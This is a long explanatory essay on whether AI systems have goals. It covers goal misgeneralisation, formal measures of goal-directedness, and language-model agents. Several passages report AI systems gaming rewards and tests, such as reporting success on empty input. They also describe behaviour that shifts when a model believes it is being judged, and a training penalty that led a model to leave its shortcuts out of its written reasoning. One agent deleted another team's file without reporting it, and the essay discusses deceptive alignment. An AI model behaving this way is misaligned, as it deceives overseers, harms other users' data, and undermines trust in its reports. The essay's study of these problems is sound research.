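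Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. In the 2023 work, an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without receiving any rewards there, would turn back to fetch a coin where the ordinary agent got stuck. These fixes were easy partly because the researchers already knew that the coin had been at the right-hand end of the level during training. Developers training a language model don't have a list of everything that happened to go along with a high score.

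A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal, just a habit of moving right and reflexes for dodging things. Langosco and colleagues propose testing for a goal by comparing how likely a system's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be under an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed system, and 0.0674 for a path that got stuck. They didn't do the calculation for CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The CoinRun experiments show that the agent reliably does something other than what it was rewarded for. It is still unclear whether an internal state selects its actions by where they lead, as a functional want would.

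### Reward without the task

The CoinRun reward was correct, but the agent scored badly on the changed levels. When designers mistakenly reward something they didn't want, a system can score very well without doing what they intended. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming.

The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, expecting it to learn to race. OpenAI reported in 2016 that the agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. Wiener's war-game machine has the same fault, because its way of winning on points loses the country.

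Turning in the lagoon earned the boat a high reward, so training made that behavior more likely. This does not require the agent to want points, and it may have contained no representation of the score.

With language models, the common case is a program that passes its tests without working. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning that some OpenAI models wrote during training. One model wrote that the tests only ran the main function and checked what it returned, then wrote a plan to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. The scoring process appears in this model's reasoning, whereas there was no evidence of that with the boat. The US standards agency NIST says developers are responsible for designing training tasks carefully enough to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

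Such cases are hard to count. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes a search for them in the work of OpenAI's o3. In one set of research tasks, METR first read the runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run from the three families of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed to produce a high score. A second set of tasks mostly allowed no unusual scores, so METR had another model search for cheating. Both the score check and the model's search raised many false alarms.

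By late 2026, rates of reward gaming differed widely between models. The security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The difference in rates suggests that reward gaming depends heavily on how developers train models and is not an unavoidable result of using rewards.

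But a low rate doesn't always mean that a model has stopped taking shortcuts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 into an environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding fits the o3 results, though, where behaviour also changed with the model's beliefs about who was judging it.

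In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the run, while words about shortcuts in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

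If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

Attempts that took a shortcut and mentioned it were more likely to lose reward than attempts that took one without mentioning it, so training made such omissions more common. That difference in reward is enough to explain the omissions, which could arise without any internal state that aimed at secrecy. One could still describe the model as having learned to hide what it was doing, and the effect is the same for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to catch shortcuts.

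### Optimisers inside the network

Training is a kind of search for weights that earn more reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers what would follow if the trained network also ran a search, looking through possible actions for those that do best by some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Because nobody wrote its objective, that objective might differ from the reward.

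The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan without being given a search program. AlphaZero doesn't count as an example of this, because its designers programmed its search. One therefore can't tell from a simple learning rule alone whether the system it trains will act only from habit. A rule that only strengthens whatever led to reward, applied to two stored numbers, gives a machine that keeps pressing for pellets after they have spoiled, but the same kind of rule can produce a planner in a large network.

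Langosco and colleagues stress that learned search and misdirected goals are separate phenomena. Their CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but they did not show that it searched. The Sokoban network searched for ways to put the boxes on the targets, which was the goal its designers intended. Neither experiment found the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues, a network that searches competently for ways to achieve an objective nobody chose.

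Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to game, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers steered the model against its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So a state that represents the grader helps select what the model does, but no one has shown that the model searches for whatever will satisfy that state, as a planner does with its goal.

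The most troubling version of the idea is deceptive alignment. If a network has its own objective and understands that training will change that objective if it scores badly, it has a reason to behave as the reward requires until training stops. In the discussion below Turner's essay, Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, wrote that this argument had always rested on Turner's point that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. In this case, those computations would include the objective that the designers would have wanted to remove.

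According to Højmark and colleagues, an Anthropic monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was reasoning about graders without writing it down. These signs appeared in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the prompt never mentioned grading. The researchers' own test, which checks whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, can't reveal whether the model has a separate objective that its good behaviour protects. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake would give the same result as one that uses approval to protect something else.

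## Tests for whether a system has a goal

Behaviour can fit more than one explanation even in systems much simpler than reward-seeking language models. When a machine acts as a goal-seeker would, an observer still has to find out whether a goal or something simpler explains its behaviour.

### The lectern and the thermostat

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

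In Dennett's view, anything that people can reliably predict in this third way has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. He raised an obvious objection himself. We can correctly predict that a lectern in a lecture hall will stay put by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If this gives the lectern beliefs and desires, everything has them.

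Dennett replied that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew it would stay where it was, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. So the stance has to predict better than a simpler description, and for the lectern "it doesn't move" predicts just as well. The thermostat, with its two switching rules, should fail for the same reason. Dennett still allowed it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, though he called it an extremely degenerate case.

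In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a "unity condition", under which we may speak of wants only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical explains every case, so adding that the creature wants food explains nothing further. Another animal may run, swim, climb and kill in response to many different smells and sounds. These episodes share only that each tends to get the animal food, so saying that it wants food meets the condition.

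The rule that the stance must predict better seems to make wants depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people particle by particle, and so wouldn't need the stance for us, just as an engineer doesn't need it for a thermostat. Dennett answered that they would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors using countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market responds to all of them in the same way. Martians who tracked only the particles wouldn't see that these were all the same order. Dennett wrote that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about its success are "perfectly objective". If he is right, it should be possible to measure that success.

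### A lamp in a maze

Imagine a robot at the fork of a maze with two arms. Before each trial, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which arm will have a lamp at its end. The robot then chooses an arm. In ten trials, it chooses the one with the lamp nine times.

One description of the robot is that it seeks the lamp and makes a mistake one time in ten. Each choice of the lamp's side then had a probability of 0.9 and the single mistake had a probability of 0.1, so the probability of this exact sequence of choices is

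0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

If the robot ignores the lamp, each choice had a probability of 0.5, and the sequence has a probability of

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The first number is about 40 times the second, so someone who thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand should now favour lamp-seeking by about 40 to 1. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against lamp-seeking should still be at about 25 to 1 against.

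The figure of 40 somewhat overstates the evidence because it uses a 10% error rate chosen after the results were in. Someone with no idea how often the robot would go wrong could instead average over all error rates from 0 to 1. The sequence then has a probability of 1/110, or about 0.0091, and the ratio falls to about 9.

Suppose the robot has a light sensor on each side and a circuit that turns it towards the brighter side but makes a mistake one time in ten. This reflex also gives the sequence a probability of 0.0387. The likelihood ratio between the goal and the reflex is exactly 1, and ten thousand more trials would not change it, because both descriptions make the same prediction every time.

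To tell the reflex from the goal, the experimenter has to intervene. She puts a barrier across the lit arm and leaves a longer route to the lamp that begins in the dark arm. A robot with only the reflex turns towards the light and hits the barrier, whereas a robot that seeks the lamp and knows the maze sets off into the dark. Suppose the robot takes the detour in four trials out of five, and again assume a 10% chance of error in each trial under either description. The probability of this sequence is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, if the robot has the goal, and 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00009, if it has only the reflex, so the sequence is 729 times as probable under the goal description.

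A defender of the reflex explanation could add a second reflex that makes the robot turn round and ignore the light for a while after it hits something. That might get it past this barrier, so the experimenter would have to build one that the two reflexes together can't handle. Each added reflex makes the explanation longer, while "it seeks the lamp" stays as short as it was. Taking the detour is good evidence of a goal, but failing to take it is much weaker evidence against one, because a robot may seek the lamp and not know the way round. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives this risk of confusing ability with aim as a reason to look inside a system as well as at its behaviour.

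### Two formal measures

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a general calculation. It describes a system as a device by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal. The calculation starts with even odds between the two. It finds how probable the observed behaviour is under a weighted mixture of rules and under a weighted mixture of goals, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence, to get the probability that the system is an agent.

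One test compared two explanations for how a triangle moved about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device would react by rule to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent would have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the result overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 for an agent. When it wandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps, although 36 would have been enough, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent. The blue balloon was hard to get to, so reaching it even by a poor route was strong evidence of a goal.

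Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. Without the search, the part of AlphaGo that suggests moves only maps positions to moves, as a reflex would, but writing out that mapping takes an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" takes four words. So a purely reactive system can count as an agent on this method if its reactions are complicated enough. The method tests for a behavioural want and leaves open whether the system has a functional one.

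In the lamp maze, the method barely distinguishes an agent from a device. If the lamp was on each side five times, a device rule that is free to learn any response to each side gives the sequence a probability of 1/180. The goal, averaged over error rates, gives it 1/110, so the odds favour an agent by only about 1.6 to 1. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues predicted this weakness. When a system has few possible behaviours, a list of them is so short that naming a goal instead barely shortens the description.

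Kenton and colleagues also objected that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay as it is in a wider pipe. A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when someone connects it to a cooler, although the thermostat and its designers together pass. For most systems trained with rewards, Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent but not the policy it produces, because the policy's weights no longer change.

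This last step is not a reliable test for goals, because a system with fixed weights can adapt to a change that shows up in its input. The robot with the key and the door picks a new route when its table changes, and the Sokoban network sometimes does so when it encounters a blocked path, although the robot's program and the network's weights stay the same.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, defined a measure that gives a degree instead of a verdict. An observer first names a decision, such as which arm to enter, and a candidate goal, such as reaching the lamp. For every level of success, she then finds the behaviour that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and a certain amount of skill. Finally she takes whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system and calculates how much better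 it does than guessing. If the robot picks the lamp's side with probability *p*, the result for each choice is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

For *p* = 0.9, the score is about 0.37 nats. A nat is a unit of evidence, based on natural logarithms, that multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so 0.37 nats multiply them by about 1.45. Ten choices multiply them by about 40, the same ratio as before. A choice between two arms can yield at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which doubles the odds. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

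A system that behaves at random scores zero, and so does any system with respect to something it can't affect. The lectern has only one option and ln 1 is 0, so it scores zero for every goal, including staying at the centre of the civilised world. A robot that picked the dark arm nine times in ten would also score 0.37 with respect to the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and consistently avoiding the lamp is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently seeking it.

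### What a score depends on

Both measures depend on which goals the observer considers. In one of the trials by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. A device explained this better when they considered only fixed goals, but an agent explained it far better when they allowed goals to switch occasionally. In the lamp maze, too, the result depends on the candidate goals. If the observer adds "seeks the left arm" with the same starting weight as "seeks the lamp", the probability on the goal side drops from 1/110 to 1/210. This is below the device's 1/180, so the verdict changes from goal to device even though the robot's behavior is the same.

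Too much freedom in choosing goals is worse than too little. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The lectern raised the same problem, and they avoid it by choosing only goals that concern the state of the world, not the system's own actions. But a system that pursues its true goal single-mindedly may get a low score if the observer leaves that goal out. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

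The choice of baseline matters as much. The robot's score of 0.37 nats measures its gain over random choice, and a light reflex that makes a mistake one time in ten gets the same score.

The score also depends on which situations the observer samples. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, and the best possible behaviour scored lower because more ways of moving would now succeed. Two systems that differ only in their opening move may get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid. If the robot can reach a charging point only by going to the lamp, it will score at least as high for reaching the lamp as for getting charged. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the system seeks something for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

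Predicting behaviour outside the sampled situations is riskier still, even for an observer who already knows the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and picks the one with the better average result. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI's past choices and their results are compatible with two internal models of the disease, and which treatment it would choose for the new patients depends on which model it has. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observations place its preference for one treatment over the other between −0.4 and 0.8, which isn't enough to tell which it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that in other cases past behaviour does rule out some choices in a new situation.

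### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states.

Rajcic and Søgaard's simplest cases alter the example of the mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every mouse behaves as if it were seeking the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard say such problems could easily be fixed, and the fix is to put some cheese in the grid. When every behaviour leads to the same result, the measure correctly gives zero, because the grid provides no evidence of a goal.

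It is harder to determine exactly what the goal is. A mouse that goes after cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want it now or later. Someone could even ask whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. For any goal that fits the mouse's behaviour so far, there is a more specific one that also fits.

Bennett answered part of this. In his example, an animal snaps at flies and sometimes catches a bit of windblown bark. It may be after flies, or after anything small and dark. To find out, he would look at the rest of its behaviour. If the animal has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies and caught the bark by mistake. The experimenter in the maze can likewise test whether the robot is after light or warmth by putting a cold lamp in one arm and a dark heater in the other. She can always think of another distinction to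 test, such as yellow light against white, so a claim about a goal is only as precise as the tests behind it. This is also true of people, since someone who wants a coffee may never have considered whether decaffeinated coffee would do.

The measure is also hard to apply when agents respond to each other. If two mice watch each other and race for the cheese, each one's choice depends on the other's, and the diagrams behind the measure don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory do allow them, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle to measuring a system that deals with people and other systems all day. But the obstacle is to calculating the measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence of the absence of a goal. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by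 controlling one of the mice, although her results will then hold only for partners like that one.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking inside systems for goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

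The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The networks only sorted points into groups and took no actions, so they had no goals in the sense at issue. Running the two sets of networks on a few points would also have told them apart. The experiment does show that raw weights are a bad place to look. Researchers who altered the activations of a single Sokoban network found the states that set its route. Another network might plan with different states, which would limit how far their findings generalize but wouldn't cast doubt on what they found in that network.

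Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching only for something yellow, in a place where the yellow thing is cheese, so nothing inside the mouse represents cheese. This is a good reason not to rely on internal states alone. But what the mouse's goal is can depend on its surroundings and still be a fact, just as whether a key fits is a fact that depends on the lock.

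Their most general argument is that the intentional stance permits several equally good readings of one system, so a measurement shows only how well a model fits the system. If we probe for intentional behaviour, they write, "we will of course find instances of it". But the measures described above don't always find it. The triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, and the lectern scores zero. Dennett had also accepted that two readings of a person might be about equally good, but he thought that whether they are is a matter of fact.

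The strongest formal support for Rajcic and Søgaard comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). It treats behaviour as the product of a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into action, with any biases and mistakes the agent has. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So an observer who assumes nothing about how rational an agent is cannot rule out any goal, even after watching the agent in every possible situation.

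The simplest explanation of a system's behaviour may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include empty ones, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. In the maze, "seeks the lamp with 10% error" and "avoids the lamp with 90% error" are such a pair. Both give the ten choices a probability of 0.0387, and they make the same predictions for every later trial.

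An observer who wants to help the robot get what it is after needs to know which of these explanations is right, though one who only wants to predict it does not. The behaviour alone can't settle this, so she needs a further assumption. For example, she could assume that errors become rarer as a task gets easier, make the lamp brighter, and see whether the robot now picks its side more or less often. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring human preferences, so their result is as much a problem for knowing what humans want as for knowing what a machine wants. They infer that people must share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree in their judgments of one another.

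Together, these arguments refute the idea that each system has one true degree of goal-directedness, which an observer could measure without choosing the candidate goals, the baseline and the situations. A claim that specifies all three, such as "in mazes like this one, lamp-seeking predicts the robot's route better than a light reflex does", can still be true, and anyone who does the calculation will get the same answer. Which goals, baseline and situations to choose depends on what someone needs to know. A warehouse manager worried about fallen boxes needs to know whether the robot will find a way round them, and she can ignore whether it seeks light or warmth until she replaces the lamps.

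Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't claim that the measures are "fundamentally misguided", and they ask researchers to state their assumptions and to use the measures only where those assumptions hold. They would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations without ascribing goals to them. But someone would have to choose which situations to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the real uses of AI agents keep changing, so this approach has the same sampling problem.

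### Telling a goal from a habit or a reflex

Psychologists make similar distinctions in animals. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Outcome devaluation, the test with the spoiled pellets, mainly checks whether the action depends on what the animal currently wants. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test called contingency degradation. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then supplies the food whether or not the animal presses. If the animal presses less, it had been tracking the link between pressing and food.

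Both tests can mislead. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that the degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions will look like habits if the experimenter doesn't reduce the value of the outcome enough. The same can happen with a machine that hasn't registered the change, so an experimenter should check that it has before concluding that it has no goal.

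Suppose that the lamp in the maze stands over a battery charger. The robot may have a reflex that turns it towards light, a habit of making whichever turns have earned it a charge, or the goal of getting charged. Five interventions separate these:

| Intervention | Reflex | Habit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the lit arm and leave a longer way round | Drives at the barrier | Drives at the barrier until practice weakens the habit | Takes the longer way, if it knows of one |
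| Fill the battery beforehand | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the lamp | Has no reason to go |
| Charge the robot wherever it goes | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the lamp, at least at first | No longer favours the lamp |
| Move the charger to the dark arm and let the robot detect it there | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the lamp until practice changes the habit | Goes to the dark arm |
| Cross the steering wires, so that "left" turns it right | Turns away from the light every time | Relearns its turns by trial and error | Corrects its steering once it detects the change |

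## Goal pursuit in language model agents

A user can give a language model agent a new goal by typing a sentence. This is easier than retraining a network, but it makes the agent's goal harder to locate, because the sentence has little effect without a model trained to act on it and a program that carries out what the model writes.

### From text predictor to agent

Pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, doesn't by itself make the network do what someone asks. If a user types "Fix the delivery dates on my website", the network may continue with a second complaint from the same customer, because complaints often come in lists. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at this stage as a dynamical system, not an optimiser. Each state leads to the next, as in the weather, but nothing selects the states to reach a particular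 outcome. Developers have to train the model to act as an optimiser. This seems right about the network as a whole, although a pretrained network can still write a few convincing paragraphs in the voice of someone pursuing a goal.

Developers next train the model on requests paired with good responses, and on people's judgements of its responses, until it usually treats a request as something to carry out. For agents, they also reward success on whole tasks. In a typical task, they give the model a faulty program, let it run commands, and reward attempts that make the program pass a set of tests. This strengthens tendencies such as reading error messages or trying a second repair when the first fails. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, models trained this way can automate a field if they know enough about it and the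 field gives exact feedback on what is correct. Programming meets both conditions, so it suits agents unusually well.

The remaining part is an ordinary program, which engineers call a harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the harness controls which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests, and how the context (the text the model receives as input) is managed. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, so anything it has learned about the job must be in the context or in a file it can open. When the context gets too long, some harnesses replace the older parts with a summary.

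### One coding task

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong year in the delivery date for orders placed on 30 December. The owner types, "Late December orders show the wrong year. Please fix this." The harness adds her message to the standing instructions, which include a rule against touching the payment code. The model writes a command that searches for the delivery code, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. The model finds that the code adds three days to the date but keeps the year of the order. It corrects the line and runs the shop's tests, two of which fail because another file relied on the old behaviour. It changes that file too and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a short report and stops.

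| Place | What it supplies | What may happen if someone changes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The outcome for this job (the right year) and the rule about payment code | Told to explain the fault and change nothing, the agent searches, reads and reports |
| Weights | Skill at finding faults, a sense of what counts as a repair, the tendency to go on after a failed test | Another model deletes the two failing tests and reports success |
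| Harness | The test results, the record of earlier steps, a limit on the number of steps | Without the record, the agent tries the same failed repair again |

The prompt resembles the goal formula in the memory of the robot with the key, since someone can read it, or overwrite it and expect different behaviour. But the robot's program fixed exactly what its formula meant. The owner's message doesn't mention next year's orders or forbid deleting tests, and she wouldn't expect to have to. The model fills these gaps from its training, so part of the goal is in the weights even when the user has chosen the task.

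The harness can supply part of the goal too. A model that gives up after every failed attempt may still get past many obstacles if its harness reruns the tests whenever it stops and restarts it with the message "The tests still fail." Like the heater, this loop measures a gap and acts again until the gap closes. The model and the harness together would then have the goal of passing the tests, though the model alone would not.

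### The character and the model

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, and two colleagues argue that a chat assistant is a character played by a language model. A model trained on a wide range of writing can continue a text in almost any voice, and its developers train it further to use the voice of a helpful assistant. On this view, any wish the assistant expresses belongs to the character, much as Hamlet's wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor.

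One argument against attributing goals to language models uses the game of twenty questions. A model may say that it has thought of an object and answer each question consistently. But if someone reruns its last answer, it may reveal a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. The model might likewise have no settled goal and merely produce what a character with some suitable goal would do next.

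Within a single task, it makes little difference to what happens whether an agent has goals of its own or is playing a character. An actor who plays a poisoner hands over a harmless drink, but an agent's commands run on real computers in either case, as they did in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The role-play view matters when the character changes, because a goal that belongs to the character should change with it, whereas a goal that belongs to the model should persist. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests something close to this on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The study had each model choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from the choices how strongly the model favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict that value from the model's activations. The probe gave harmful tasks lower values than harmless ones,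 but the order reversed when the model was playing an evil character.

This is what Shanahan's view predicts. But the same probe worked to some extent for several characters, and when the researchers added its direction to the activations for a task's description, it strongly affected which task the model then completed. In the assistant's role, the added direction changed the model's choices without making it measurably more evil. So the model seems to have an internal scale for how favourable something is to the current character. What scores well depends largely on the character, but a state on that scale still helps to select actions, as a functional want does.

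In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models given different personas had recognisably different priorities in games, but the precise form of those priorities varied between models and between games. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing both its persona and the underlying model.

### Whether agents use their full ability

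People often confuse three claims about language model agents, each of which needs different evidence: that an agent pursues the goal in its prompt, that it keeps pursuing that goal when it meets obstacles, and that it has a goal of its own that persists across tasks.

Task scores are poor evidence even for the claim about assigned goals, because an agent may fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how far a model uses the ability it has:

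goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a random pair averages 15 centimetres. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. Suppose a model could build towers averaging 17 centimetres by measuring as carefully as it is able to, but its actual towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that is bad at the task can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

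To estimate the model's full ability, the researchers tested each skill separately. For example, they asked the model only for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. In other tasks, the model had to design two towers of nearly equal height, with or without stacking the blocks.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took these tests in March and April 2025. Most did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the blocks' heights to build a tower than when measuring height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order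 on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell short of what it could do. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. If so, a low score shows that the goal in the prompt was competing with goals learned in training, not that the model lacked goals.

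*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found a similar competition in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a marked square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The researchers rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model, unlike the CoinRun agent, wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

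The researchers then added other things the model might pursue. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those attempts, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

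The agent trained on mazes with chests also collected useless keys, but its rewards had made collecting keys worthwhile, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's instructions gave it no reason to pursue one. The researchers conjecture that training led GPT-OSS-20B to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

The researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations. The map was inaccurate, but on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. This is some evidence that the model had merely misjudged where things were, but it isn't conclusive. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid somewhat better than the decoded map, so the decoding must have missed something. The researchers also replaced activations to move the goal on the model's map, but this changed the model's choices only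 when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Nobody has yet found a single state that holds this model's goal.

### Goals that the agent must work out

In the grid, the researchers told the model which square to reach. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, the agent has to work out what counts as winning, what the objects are and what the controls do. The prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest contains only instructions on how to reply and a note that the reply will carry over to the next turn.

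The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo action and a way to select a square. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers avoided familiar symbols, such as green for "go". They rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening levels. A player must therefore experiment to learn how the game works, guess what finishes a level, and test the guess.

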